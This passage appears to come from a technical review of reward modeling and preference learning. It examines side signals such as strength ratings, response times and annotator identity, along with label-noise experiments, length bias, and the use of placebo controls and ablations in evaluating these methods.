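| DPO-PoP random, k = 1 | 57% |
| DPO-PoP random, k = 2 | 71% |
| DPO-PoP random, k = 4 | 77% |
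| DPO-PoP random, k = 16 | 72% |

The paper highlights a 17-point advantage over score-based margins in this setting (77% versus 60%). At an equal number of steps, DPO-PoP did slightly worse than score-based margins. The paper suggests that a small k gives the policy too few comparisons to learn accurate margins. That may be right, but longer training would produce the same pattern, and the two-pass baselines cover only the full dataset.

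The same caution applies to the paper's most realistic test, in which GPT-4.1 supplied the strength labels for 5,000 pairs. Its labels agreed with the order of UltraFeedback's scores 75.4% of the time. Against plain DPO, the random variant had a win rate of 62.2% and the score-based margin 56.9%. DPO-PoP again had twice as many steps. Accuracy was almost identical to plain DPO's, at 62.98% against 62.84%.

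### An audit of human strength ratings

All of these scores came from language models. Khorasani and colleagues audited human ratings in HelpSteer3, where annotators choose a response and rate the strength of their preference from 1 to 3. They set aside one annotator's judgment at a time and kept the case only if all the remaining annotators had chosen the same response. They then checked whether the held-out annotator was more likely to agree when the others' preference was stronger.

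| Average strength of the other annotators | Held-out judgments | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

Agreement was 3.65 points higher in the group with the strongest preferences than in the group with the weakest (95% interval 2.98 to 4.32). The researchers also ran a permutation test, shuffling the preference strengths 10,000 times among pairs from the same domain. The correlation between strength and agreement was 0.29 in the real data, and none of the shuffles produced a correlation that high. The researchers had fixed the groups and the criteria for success in advance, and a larger partition of the data gave a similar result.

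None of the 3,929 judgments in the upper two groups went against the others, which is suspicious because people make mistakes. A filter on the data could produce this pattern. Suppose the dataset's creators had discarded every pair on which two annotators' scores differed by more than two points, counting preferences for one response as positive and for the other as negative. An annotator who chose −1 could then contradict someone who chose 1 but not someone who chose 2. Disagreement would be possible only where the others' preferences were weakest, whatever the annotators thought. The permutation test can't rule this out, because shuffling the strengths also breaks any link that a filter created.

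Even if the ratings are informative, a loss may make little use of them. The same paper compares policies trained with margins proportional to human strength ratings against plain DPO, using Skywork-Reward-V2 as the judge. On 800 prompts, an 8B model trained with these margins won 54.8% of the time, with a 95% interval from 51.4% to 58.2%. A 1B model won 50.6%, which is indistinguishable from no gain. SimPO, which uses no strength ratings, won 58.9% at 8B and 51.2% at 1B. SimPO also differs from DPO in other ways, such as dividing by response length, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. But it does show that changing the loss can help more than adding strength ratings to DPO.

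### Margins from synthetic annotators

Most datasets have one judgment per pair and no strength rating. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) estimates preference strength by having Llama 3 70B judge each training pair ten times, with some randomness in its answers. The margin is 1 if the ten judgments are unanimous, 0.6 if they split eight to two, and 0 if they split evenly.

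The goal was a reward model that predicts what share of people would prefer each response. For a test set of 150 pairs, three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would choose response A. The correlation between predictions and these estimates rose from 0.734 to 0.749 on the 100 pairs from the training datasets, and from 0.377 to 0.488 on the 50 pairs from other datasets. The gain was concentrated on prompts with several acceptable answers, where a measure of disagreement ought to help. The correlation rose from 0.572 to 0.626 on those prompts and did not improve on prompts with a single correct answer.

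The comparison can't show that the preference information in the margins caused the gain. The researchers downloaded the baseline reward model, but they trained the new model themselves, tried several learning rates and kept the best. They report no results for a model trained with constant or shuffled margins, or for one retrained without a margin. The paper also describes the method as regularization. With only 50 pairs from new datasets, a difference of 0.11 between correlations could easily be chance.

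The margin formula also discards the direction of the synthetic judgments. If all ten favor the response that the human annotator rejected, the margin is still 1, and training pushes hardest toward a label that every synthetic judgment contradicts. Padmakumar and colleagues could have tested the value of the judgments more directly by using them as soft labels, which keep the direction. Ten answers from one model measure that model's uncertainty, which may differ from disagreement among people.

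### Why response time could carry strength

Response times take almost no effort to record. Psychologists have found that people tend to decide faster when they strongly prefer one option. The drift-diffusion model offers an explanation by treating a decision as the accumulation of noisy evidence. The total starts at zero and drifts toward the better option at a rate r, the difference between the two options' values, while random noise pushes it up and down. The person decides when the total reaches a barrier at +a or −a.

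Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use two known results about this process. The probability of choosing the first option is σ(2ar), which is the Bradley-Terry model with a different scale. The average decision time is a · tanh(ar)/r, or a² when the options are equally good.

When a = 1, a person chooses the better option 98.2% of the time if the value difference is 2, and 99.97% of the time if it is 4. It would take a great many choices to tell these cases apart, but the average decision times, 0.48 and 0.25, differ by a factor of almost two. Choices are more informative than times when the decision is close. As the difference rises from 0 to 0.5, the chance of choosing the better option rises from 50% to 73%, while the average time only drops from 1 to 0.92. Response time is therefore most useful for measuring strong preferences and adds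 little when the annotator could easily have chosen either response.

Dividing the average choice, coded as +1 or −1, by the average time gives r exactly when a = 1. In practice the average time for a pair is unknown, because each pair usually has one response time. If a model of decision times overestimates the average by 10%, the estimated reward difference comes out about 9% too small. Sawarni and colleagues designed a loss that is much less sensitive to such errors:

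(Y − (T − t) r̃ − r t)²,

where Y is the choice, T the recorded time, t the predicted average time, r̃ a rough first estimate of the reward difference and r the estimate being trained. If r̃ happens to be correct, an error in t has no effect on the average result. If t is 10% too high and r̃ is 10% too low, the final error is about 1%, because the two errors multiply.

For linear reward functions, they proved that the error of the ordinary loss grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the error of their loss grows only polynomially. The new loss also did better in experiments with linear models, small neural networks and image preferences. But the researchers simulated every response time in these experiments from the same drift-diffusion model that the loss assumes. The image experiment used prompts and pictures from a real dataset, but its choices were also simulated. The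 results therefore show how much response times could contribute if they followed the model exactly. Testing whether annotators' recorded times do so would require human data and a comparison arm with shuffled times.

### ResponseRank with permuted times

Kaufmann and colleagues provide both. Their method, ResponseRank, assumes only that faster decisions indicate stronger preferences within a group of similar comparisons, such as those by one annotator. It ranks the comparisons in a group from fastest to slowest and trains the reward gaps to follow the same order. For a ranking of two pairs, where d₁ is the gap of the faster decision and d₂ that of the slower one, the model assigns the ranking a probability of

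e^(d₁)/(e^(d₁) + e^(d₂) + 1) × e^(d₂)/(e^(d₂) + 1).

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. The 1 in each denominator stands for an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero. This comparison has to be ranked last, so training also pushes both gaps to be positive. With only one pair in a group, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry loss.

Ranking the pairs at random is regularization in the sense used here, because it pulls their gaps toward each other and keeps any one gap from growing much larger than the rest. Suppose that two pairs have gaps of 4 and 1. Averaged over both possible orders, the loss narrows the larger gap with a strength of 0.43 and widens the smaller one with a strength of 0.59. The ordinary loss would leave the larger gap almost unchanged.

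In simulations with 50 training comparisons, the researchers divided the data into five groups with different decision speeds and tested three ways of generating choices and response times. The table gives average accuracy over 100 runs.

| Simulated data | Bradley-Terry | Permuted times | Real times | Placebo gain | Signal gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 77.7% | 69.0% | 82.1% | −8.7 | 13.1 |
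| Random choices and times | 76.9% | 67.3% | 80.8% | −9.6 | 13.5 |
| Drift-diffusion | 76.3% | 67.2% | 77.7% | −9.1 | 10.5 |

The permuted times did serious harm, so the method's advantage can't come from regularization here. But the signal gain greatly overstates the benefit of recording response times, which improves on the ordinary loss by 1.4 to 4.4 points. The benefit is smallest for the drift-diffusion data, the most psychologically realistic of the three.

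### Response times from human annotators

For human data, Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, in which 227 people compared responses from language models. Each comparison has four annotations, which record how long the annotator took and whether the preference was slight or clear. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on one randomly chosen annotation per comparison and repeated every arm with 30 random seeds. They tested the reward models on held-out MultiPref comparisons and on *RewardBench 2*.

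| Training arm | MultiPref | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, three passes | 70.9% | 52.6% |
| Bradley-Terry, two passes | 74.2% | 51.1% |
| Random rankings | 72.2% | 47.7% |
| Rankings by response time | 72.4% | 47.2% |
| Rankings by stated strength | 73.9% | 53.2% |

Response times raised MultiPref accuracy by 1.5 points over the three-pass baseline, but random rankings raised it by 1.3. The 0.2-point difference is well within the margin of error, and on *RewardBench 2* the real times did slightly worse than random ones. Stopping the baseline one pass earlier raised MultiPref accuracy by 3.3 points, more than twice the gain from response times. A paper that reported only MultiPref accuracy and the three-pass baseline would have made this placebo gain look like an effect of response times.

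The reason is that the recorded times had almost no relation to agreement among the four annotators, which Kaufmann and colleagues used as a stand-in for true preference strength. The correlation was only −0.05 overall and −0.08 within a single annotator's comparisons. Times depended much more on text length, with a correlation of 0.47. Longer texts also had slightly less agreement, and controlling for length as well weakened the within-annotator correlation to −0.05. The recorded times also covered much more than the decision, because annotators spent part of them rating helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and justifying their answers. A tool that recorded only the time to a simple choice might give a better signal.

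Stated strength carried a signal, beating random rankings by 1.7 points on MultiPref and 5.5 on *RewardBench 2*. Compared with the better Bradley-Terry baseline on each test, however, it was 0.3 points behind on one and 0.6 ahead on the other, and neither difference is convincing. The comparison with random rankings also somewhat favored stated strength, because a third of the comparisons in the stated-strength arm had no partner with a different rating and went back to the ordinary loss, so they avoided the harm that random rankings do.

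Agreement among all four annotators worked best, at 55.6% on *RewardBench 2*, 3 points above the baseline. This gain depended on the agreement signal, since performance dropped below the baseline when the researchers randomly shuffled half of the agreement values. ResponseRank also has to keep ranked comparisons together in a batch, so the researchers tested the ordinary loss with the same batches. This raised the ordinary loss's MultiPref accuracy by 0.9 points. On *RewardBench 2* the change was 0.4 points and not significant, so batching explains little of the 3-point gain there.

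Measuring agreement takes four annotations where the baseline uses one. Its benefit also depends on how it enters the loss. Turning the same agreement values into soft labels for the Bradley-Terry loss gained only 0.5 points on *RewardBench 2*, which is not significant. A team that had tried only soft labels might have concluded that agreement was useless.

### Gaze features predicted from text

Eye movements show which words a reader dwells on or rereads. In *Seeing Eye to AI* (2024), Lopez-Cardona and colleagues added gaze features to reward models and reported higher accuracy on standard preference datasets. Their method, GazeReward, predicts these features from the text of each response using a separate model trained on other readers' eye-tracking data, so it does not require tracking the annotators' eyes.

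Because the features are computed from the text, they contain nothing about the annotator or about what happened during the comparison. Like any such signal, they can only make the information in the text easier to use. A predictor trained on real eye movements may have learned which words are difficult or surprising, and a reward model could benefit from being given this information instead of having to learn it.

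The gain could also come from the additional inputs and the layers that process them. Comparing GazeReward with a reward model that lacks the features can't separate these explanations. One placebo would use a gaze predictor with random weights, so the features would still depend on the text but carry no information about human reading. Another would give each response the gaze features of a different response of the same length. If the real features outperformed both placebos, knowledge about reading would be the likely cause. Even that result would be little evidence about the value of recording annotators' eye movements.

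### Annotator identity and groups

Annotator identity can make other signals comparable, and it can also predict choices directly. ResponseRank uses it to make response times comparable, by ranking each annotator's decisions separately. In the noise-free simulation, ranking all decisions together reduced accuracy from 82.1% to 73.3%, below the 77.7% of the ordinary loss, because a slow annotator's strong preferences looked weak. Without speed differences between groups, separate and joint rankings did about equally well (81.5% and 81.2%). On MultiPref, where response times carried almost no signal, ranking by annotator made little difference.

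For direct prediction, researchers often group annotators by traits such as age or gender. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether this helps in detecting toxic content, a task on which people often disagree. They started with a network that predicted each annotator's labels individually and added layers shared by annotators from the same demographic group, but this did not significantly improve the predictions. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring an individual's behavior from a group average. Even if women on average rate a comment as more toxic than men do, gender may be a poor predictor of how a particular woman will rate it.

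Shared layers add parameters regardless of who belongs to which group. If they had helped, the natural placebo would have been to assign annotators at random to groups of the same sizes. This placebo has a weakness when the same annotators appear in the training and test data, because a combination of age, gender, education and other traits can be nearly unique, and a model may use it to identify one person and learn their habits.

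*Beyond Demographics* (2025), a follow-up by Orlikowski and colleagues, found this in practice. Language models fine-tuned on five annotation tasks predicted labels better when given annotators' demographic traits, but most of the gain came from learning how specific annotators behaved. The models learned little about any connection between demographics and labels. The side signal carried real information, so a comparison with a fully shuffled arm would have shown a signal gain. Only a test on new annotators can show whether that information is about the group, and this is the test that matters for a reward model that will serve people who never labeled anything.

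## What reward models learn when preference labels are corrupted

The controls described so far shuffled or replaced data recorded alongside the annotators' choices. Researchers can also corrupt the choices themselves by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in some of the training pairs. Swapping a random half of the pairs creates a placebo arm for the labels, since they are then no more accurate than chance. Swapping fewer shows how much a reward model's performance depends on correct labels.

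A reward model trained with 20% or 30% of its labels wrong often loses only a few points of accuracy. Simple arithmetic shows that the loss can be this small even when the original labels were informative.

### Why random flips preserve the order

Suppose a share p of annotators would choose response A over response B, and researchers flip each recorded label with probability ε. A label in the final dataset favors A if it did so originally and escaped flipping, or if it favored B and got flipped. The probability of this is

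p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

p′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½).

As long as ε is below 0.5, the factor 1 − 2ε is positive, so most labels would still favor the response that most annotators prefer. In the earlier pair, seven in ten annotators choose A. Flipping 30% of labels changes the probability that a label favors A to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. The best reward gap falls from 0.85 to log(0.58/0.42), or 0.32, but A still scores higher. Larger gaps shrink more. If 95% of annotators choose A, the same flips reduce the best gap from 2.94 to 0.75.

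*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derived the same formula and checked it on a single pair whose true preference was certain. The reward model's predicted probability settled near 0.8 when 20% of labels were flipped and near 0.6 when 40% were.

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, pairwise accuracy wouldn't fall until the flip rate ε reached 0.5. With a finite dataset it falls sooner, because flipping weakens the signal but leaves the chance variation about as large. Chowdhury and colleagues derived a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε) for the estimation error, which is 2.5 when 30% of labels are flipped. Estimation error usually falls with the square root of the number of pairs, so making up for the flips would take about six times as many pairs. If accuracy barely changes, the dataset was probably large enough to compensate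 for the weaker signal, and the labels may still be the reward model's only source of information about preferences.

### How far accuracy falls

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models from four base models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They conclude that performance is unaffected until 30% to 40% of the labels are wrong, but their figures show losses at 30%, where the reward models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their peak accuracy. These percentages understate the loss, because guessing alone would keep a large part of peak accuracy. A model with a peak accuracy of 70% that kept 90% of it would score 63%, losing about a third of its advantage over guessing. If it kept 78.9%, as Llama 2 7B did on Anthropic's data, it would score 55%.

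The flips also pulled predicted probabilities toward 0.5, as the formula implies. On UltraFeedback this improved calibration, the match between a model's predicted probabilities and how often it is right. Flipping 30% of the labels cut the calibration error from 0.183 to 0.086. Because meaningless label changes can improve calibration this much, a team that credits a side signal with better calibration needs a placebo arm for that claim too.

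In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) measured reward gaps as well as accuracy, using about 161,000 of Anthropic's preference pairs and two base models, DeBERTa with 86 million parameters and Gemma 2 with 2 billion. DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.9 points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20%, 4.5 points with 30%, and 17.4 points with 50%, which left it at chance level. The 4.5-point drop is about a quarter of DeBERTa's original margin over chance and is larger than most of the gains from new loss functions and side signals, although Wu describes accuracy as virtually unchanged at moderate corruption.

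Flipping labels also changed many more rankings than the change in accuracy suggests. With 10% of the training labels flipped, DeBERTa ranked 11% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels, and with 30% flipped, the figure was 20%. Many of these changes cancelled out in the accuracy score because some corrected a wrong ranking and others made a correct one wrong.

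The average reward gap halved at 16.3% corruption for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. According to the formula, small gaps should halve at 25% and larger ones sooner. DeBERTa's result fits this, but Gemma's gap took more corruption to halve than expected. Wu suggests that larger models withstand noise better, but the two models also differ in architecture.

Wu also reports that the correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with 50% flips, but the first figure is a Pearson correlation and the second is a rank correlation. The Pearson correlation rose to 0.29 with 30% flips and fell to 0.15 with 50%. The rank correlation of 0.39 is still surprising, because labels flipped half the time are random and a model can't learn a preference for longer responses from them. The ordering probably comes from the pretrained network, so a reward model's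 length bias is not always learned from annotators.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) corrupted graded labels instead of binary ones. They trained an 8B model on HelpSteer2 after replacing some of its ratings with random draws from the seven levels, which run from −3 (the first response is much worse) to 3 (much better).

| Ratings replaced | Ratings that now point the wrong way | RewardBench accuracy |
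|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% |

The middle column assumes that no original rating was a tie or favored the wrong response. Three of the seven levels favor the originally preferred response, three favor the other and one is a tie, so fewer than half of the replacements reverse a preference. Replacing half of the ratings weakens the signal about as much as flipping a quarter of binary labels, so "50% noise" overstates how much corruption the model withstood.

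Afsharrad and colleagues also moved ratings up or down one level at random, which can turn a slight preference into a tie but cannot reverse it. With every rating moved, accuracy was 84.6%, as good as with the original ratings, so exact strength ratings evidently contributed little to this benchmark score. The comparison is rough, because accuracy was only 80.8% with three quarters of the ratings moved. More corruption should not improve accuracy, so this gap of nearly four points must come largely from differences between training runs.

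### Best-of-n with corrupted reward models

Wu tested how smaller gaps and changed rankings affect a policy's outputs by having a language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Each corrupted reward model selected the response it scored highest for each prompt, and a reward model trained on the original labels provided the gold reward. Selecting with the uncorrupted model raised the average gold reward by 0.335 over random selection. Corruption reduced this gain, to effectively zero when 50% of the labels were flipped.

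Every corrupted model still gave higher scores to the responses it selected as n increased, because the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first 32. As in overoptimization, the scores rose while quality didn't. The gold reward shares the original labels' biases, so the experiment measures how far the corrupted models depart from the uncorrupted one and provides little evidence about whether people would like the responses.

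Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by using GPT-5 as the judge. Their reward models picked the best of 20 responses, and GPT-5 compared each pick with the policy's default output.

| Reward model and data | No added flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, Anthropic dialogues | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3B, Reddit summaries | 79.4% | 76.4% | 69.1% |
| Qwen 1.7B, Anthropic dialogues | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% |
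| Qwen 1.7B, Reddit summaries | 81.3% | 76.2% | 63.3% |

On Anthropic's dialogues, the Llama reward model was still useful with 40% of the preference labels flipped, while the Qwen reward model lost more than half its advantage with 20% flipped. It therefore seems unlikely that all reward models can tolerate the same rate of label noise.

Wang and colleagues also tested a loss that builds the flips into the model's prediction. Apart from a constant, it is

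−log[(1 − ε)σ(d) + εσ(−d)].

Label smoothing averages the losses for the two possible labels, whereas this loss averages their probabilities before taking the logarithm. The difference matters most for pairs that the model ranks firmly against their labels. At a gap of −3 with ε = 0.2, the ordinary loss pushes the gap toward the label with a strength of 0.95, compared with 0.12 under this loss. The model therefore largely ignores labels that contradict what it has learned from other pairs. With 40% flips on the Reddit summaries, this loss raised Llama's win rate from 69.1% to 77.5%, while label smoothing reached 69.9%. The loss uses the same ε for every pair and requires no new data, so the improvement comes from better use of the existing labels. However, the loss could also lead a model to ignore correct labels on pairs that it finds difficult.

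### Swapped choices that annotators didn't notice

Wu also tested whether people notice when someone else changes their choices. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's data. After some choices, Wu showed participants the response they had selected on a new page and asked why they chose it. Four times per participant, Wu showed the rejected response instead.

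Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected (95% interval 86.2% to 94.2%). Psychologists call this choice blindness and had previously found it with photos of faces and with moral opinions. Of the 182 undetected swaps, participants justified the swapped response by its own content in 42. One praised a clear list of steps that appeared only in the response they had rejected. In 69 cases their reason fit the response they had originally chosen, and in 71 it was too vague to match either.

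Participants made their choices before the swap, so an ordinary dataset would have recorded them correctly, and the 91% is not an error rate for preference labels. Participants also saw only one response on the second page and had to remember the other. The 69 reasons that matched the original choice suggest that many people kept some trace of their preference even when they didn't object.

The experiment weakens the idea that a label reflects a settled value. About a fifth of the time, people defended a response they had rejected moments earlier, which suggests that the preference was slight or that they formed it on the spot. Written justifications are also poor evidence that a label is sound, because people can justify a choice they never made. Having annotators repeat their choices after a delay would test stability more directly, and Wu lists this as future work.

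Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. If labelers err independently, as the earlier calculation assumed, this would imply an error rate of about 33%. That estimate is crude, but it suggests that the experiments added artificial flips to labels that people already often disagreed on.

### Noise that follows a pattern

Random flips weaken every feature's link with the labels by the same factor. Errors that depend on the content of a pair can reverse one link and leave the others unchanged. Suppose that annotators preferred the longer response in 600 of 1,000 pairs. Flipping a random 30% of labels leaves about 540 pairs that favor the longer response, so the link with length weakens but keeps its direction. If all 300 flips instead fall among the 600 pairs where the longer response won, the labels favor the shorter response in 700 pairs, and a reward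 model can lower its loss by learning that shorter is better.

The overall error rate is 30% in both cases. In the second case, ε is 0.5 for pairs where the longer response won and zero for the rest, so the formula for random flips doesn't apply. Collecting more data doesn't help, because it averages out random errors but makes a consistent pattern easier to learn.

In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) compared the two types of noise by training a 2.8-billion-parameter policy on Anthropic's data with labels flipped either at random or in a way that favored shorter responses. The table gives pairwise accuracy for plain DPO; Dr. DPO, a variant designed to withstand noise; and their own method, GAPO. GAPO gives less weight to pairs whose gap shrinks sharply when the policy's parameters change slightly.

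| Labels flipped | DPO, random | DPO, by length | Dr. DPO, random | Dr. DPO, by length | GAPO, random | GAPO, by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.2% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% | 65.4% | 62.1% | 65.6% | 63.3% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% | 64.2% | 49.2% | 64.9% | 58.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% | 62.7% | 48.3% | 62.8% | 56.6% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% | 58.8% | 44.9% | 59.8% | 52.0% |

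With 10% of labels flipped, DPO lost 1 point to random noise and 11.6 points to length-dependent noise. The exact size of the second loss is doubtful, since DPO did better with 20% of labels flipped than with 10%. But length-dependent noise clearly did more harm than random noise with all three methods. Despite its resistance to random noise, Dr. DPO fell below 50% under length-dependent noise, so it had learned to prefer the wrong response more often than not.

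Label noise can also be concentrated in easy or hard pairs. Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the largest reward gaps (the easy pairs) and, in a separate experiment, on the 30% with the smallest (the hard pairs). Reversing the easy pairs preserved most of the signal, but reversing the hard pairs removed nearly all of it. With the hard pairs reversed, DeBERTa ranked 40% of test pairs differently from the model trained on uncorrupted labels, almost as many as after training on pure noise.

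This result is worrying because people are most likely to mislabel close pairs. It is also puzzling because labels on close pairs should be the closest to random, so reversing them should remove little information. Wu argues that close pairs supply most of the learning signal. That is true when labels are correct, but a reversed easy pair has a large negative reward gap and produces a larger gradient than a reversed close pair. Whether close pairs are especially important remains uncertain until other datasets give the same result.

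### Accuracy without the intended information

A reward model will use any feature that predicts the labels, even if the labels are corrupted. Withholding the information that annotators were supposed to judge can show which features are sufficient. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cut off the end of every training response and trained 2B reward models on what was left. The table gives the models' accuracy on RewardBench.

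| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 70.0% | 69.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 63.6% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 62.4% | 55.6% |

The second half of each response contributed little to these scores. The result was similar for policies trained with DPO, whose length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 24.9% when trained on full responses and 25.2% when trained on the first half. Training on only the first quarter gave 21.1%, slightly below the model's 21.5% before DPO.

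The opening of a response is sometimes enough to judge it, as when it gives a wrong answer. But a reward model trained only on openings may miss an error in the last step of a proof. Qi and colleagues warn that training on truncated responses may improve metrics while moving a model further from human values.

Truncating responses to a fixed percentage also preserves their relative lengths. Cutting responses of 500 and 200 words to 40% leaves 200 and 80 words, so the longer one is still two and a half times as long. A reward model that relies on length would therefore pass this test easily. Cutting both responses to the same number of words would remove the length difference.

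In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) trained policies with a reward that depended only on response length, and this reproduced most of the improvement that RLHF had made over supervised fine-tuning in their three settings. They traced the reliance on length mainly to reward models, which readily pick up length biases in preference data. The finding is from an earlier generation of models, and later evaluations such as AlpacaEval 2 correct for length. A length-only reward is still a useful baseline, which a new reward model should beat before anyone concludes that it has learned preferences.

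How much of the link with length is a mistake remains unsettled. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a method for removing the link but acknowledges that people often favor detailed answers and sometimes explicitly ask for long ones.

Permutation tests can detect a link between preference labels and a feature of the responses, but they can't show whether the link comes from considered judgment or a reaction to a surface feature. For example, if annotators prefer the longer response in 600 of 1,000 pairs, the link between length and preference is more than six standard deviations from what shuffled labels would produce. That link is real and will probably reappear in new data from the same annotators, even if it doesn't reflect considered judgment.

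A good answer to one question is usually a bad answer to another, so changing the prompt tests whether a reward model uses it. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) took an 8B reward model with strong benchmark results and replaced the prompts in its training pairs with random ones from the same data. Both responses were then usually off topic, yet the reward gaps between them stayed centered on their original values, so the model's preferences in these pairs depended mostly on the responses alone. Ordinary training allows this because most responses appear with only one prompt, and a model can lower its loss without using the prompt.

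Some qualities, such as clear grammar, make a response better whatever the question. Mao and colleagues created cases where ignoring the prompt leads to errors by adding copies of Reddit pairs with the labels reversed and a new request in the prompt. The request was for the shortest possible answer if the longer response had originally won, and for the longest otherwise. A reward model can use the prompt to fit both the original and reversed labels, but if it ignores the prompt, the copies are equivalent to pairs with flipped labels.

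Ordinary training on the expanded data lowered a 1B reward model's RewardBench accuracy from 52.0% to 46.4%, and the model came to favor the responses that readers had originally rejected. Mao and colleagues' method, which prioritizes pairs that the model can't yet rank from the responses alone, reached 51.6%. All three scores are close to guessing, so they are weak evidence of the method's value. In a larger test with 300,000 pairs and an 8B model, the method raised accuracy from 72% to 82%. The main comparison has no arm that prioritizes randomly chosen pairs, so it doesn't show how much of the 10-point gain came from the choice of pairs.

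## Seeds, tuning and statistics in reward model ablations

In an ablation, researchers retrain a model without one part of the method and attribute the drop in accuracy to the missing part. The drop measures what that part contributes with everything else in place, at the settings the researchers used. It identifies the cause of a gain only if nothing else changed, and other things often change in reward model ablations.

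Extra computation, such as DPO-PoP's doubled training steps, is the easiest difference to spot, while a change in step size is harder to see. Suppose a method multiplies each pair's loss by a confidence rating that averages 2. Under plain gradient descent, this doubles the average update, so removing the ratings also halves the effective learning rate. Dividing the ratings by their average avoids this. Data order can also change by accident. If a method draws extra random numbers from the generator that shuffles the data, every later draw changes, and two arms with the same seed train on their pairs in different orders. A component that shrinks reward gaps also changes the reward's strength relative to the KL penalty during policy training, even if pairwise accuracy stays the same.

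In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) criticized papers that bundled several changes when only one of them produced the improvement. They cited work by Melis and colleagues in which the LSTM, a network design that had hardly changed since 1997, beat a series of newer designs when all were tuned equally well. Lipton and Steinhardt wanted more ablations, but called ablation "neither necessary nor sufficient" for understanding a method.

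### A regularizer that mattered only in combination

Removing parts one at a time can give a badly wrong estimate of their value. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trains reward models for individual users, each of whom has labeled at most 150 pairs. It adds a large pool of responses without preference labels. The model predicts whether each user would like a given response, then trains on its more confident predictions.

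Judging a single response requires scores that are comparable across prompts, which the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't provide. A model that scores the preferred and rejected responses 101 and 100 on one prompt, and 1 and 0 on another, ranks both pairs correctly, but the rejected response on the first prompt scores far above the preferred response on the second. PerSPL therefore penalizes the square of each pair's average score, which would pull both pairs toward 0.5 and −0.5. This centering penalty is regularization because it carries no information about which response is better.

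Xu and colleagues trained all four combinations of the two parts with five seeds each. The table gives pairwise accuracy for users whose labels were in the main training data. The HelpSteer2 users are simulated, and those in the "varied" group differ more in what they value.

| Data | Neither part | Centering only | Unlabeled responses only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 70.9% | 70.9% | 66.5% | 71.6% |
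| HelpSteer2, varied users | 65.4% | 65.5% | 62.5% | 66.0% |
| Reddit, 100 labels per user | 69.5% | 69.4% | 63.7% | 70.7% |
| Reddit, 150 labels per user | 69.0% | 69.1% | 62.5% | 70.9% |

Centering, the regularizer, changed accuracy by −0.1 to +0.1 points on its own. The unlabeled responses lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.5 points without centering and raised it by 0.5 to 1.8 points with it. An ablation that only removed parts from the full method would have shown a loss of 3.5 to 8.4 points from removing centering, making centering appear to contribute several times the method's total gain of 0.6 to 1.9 points.

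The experiment is good evidence that centering doesn't help as an ordinary regularizer. It doesn't show why the unlabeled responses help. The model labels these responses using its own scores, with no new judgments by users, so training on them could itself be a form of regularization. Shuffling those labels among the responses would test this, but none of the four combinations did so. All four also used the full method's other settings, which may have hurt the model that had neither centering nor the unlabeled responses. For new users, adding the unlabeled responses to centering gained only 0.0 to 0.6 points, and three of the four intervals include zero.

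Another experiment in the same paper is an unintended placebo test. When the researchers flipped half of the users' labels at random, PerSPL was 6.69 points more accurate than the strongest competing method. This was its largest lead at any noise level, and the users' preferences can't have produced it.

### Unequal tuning

Tuning can matter more than the method under test. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained DPO policies with many combinations of learning rate and β. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the best and worst of 16 combinations differed by about 295 Elo points, which means the best would win about 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. DPO improved on its starting model by 176 points, but the policy trained with the worst settings scored below the starting model. The best settings also changed with model size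 and training data, so a team can't safely copy them from another paper.

Research on optimizers shows that a reported gain can shrink when the baseline is tuned well. Earlier work had claimed that alternatives to AdamW, the standard choice, were 1.4 to 2 times as fast. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and Ma (2025) carefully tuned ten optimizers at four model sizes and found that the alternatives were only 1.1 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW for the largest models.

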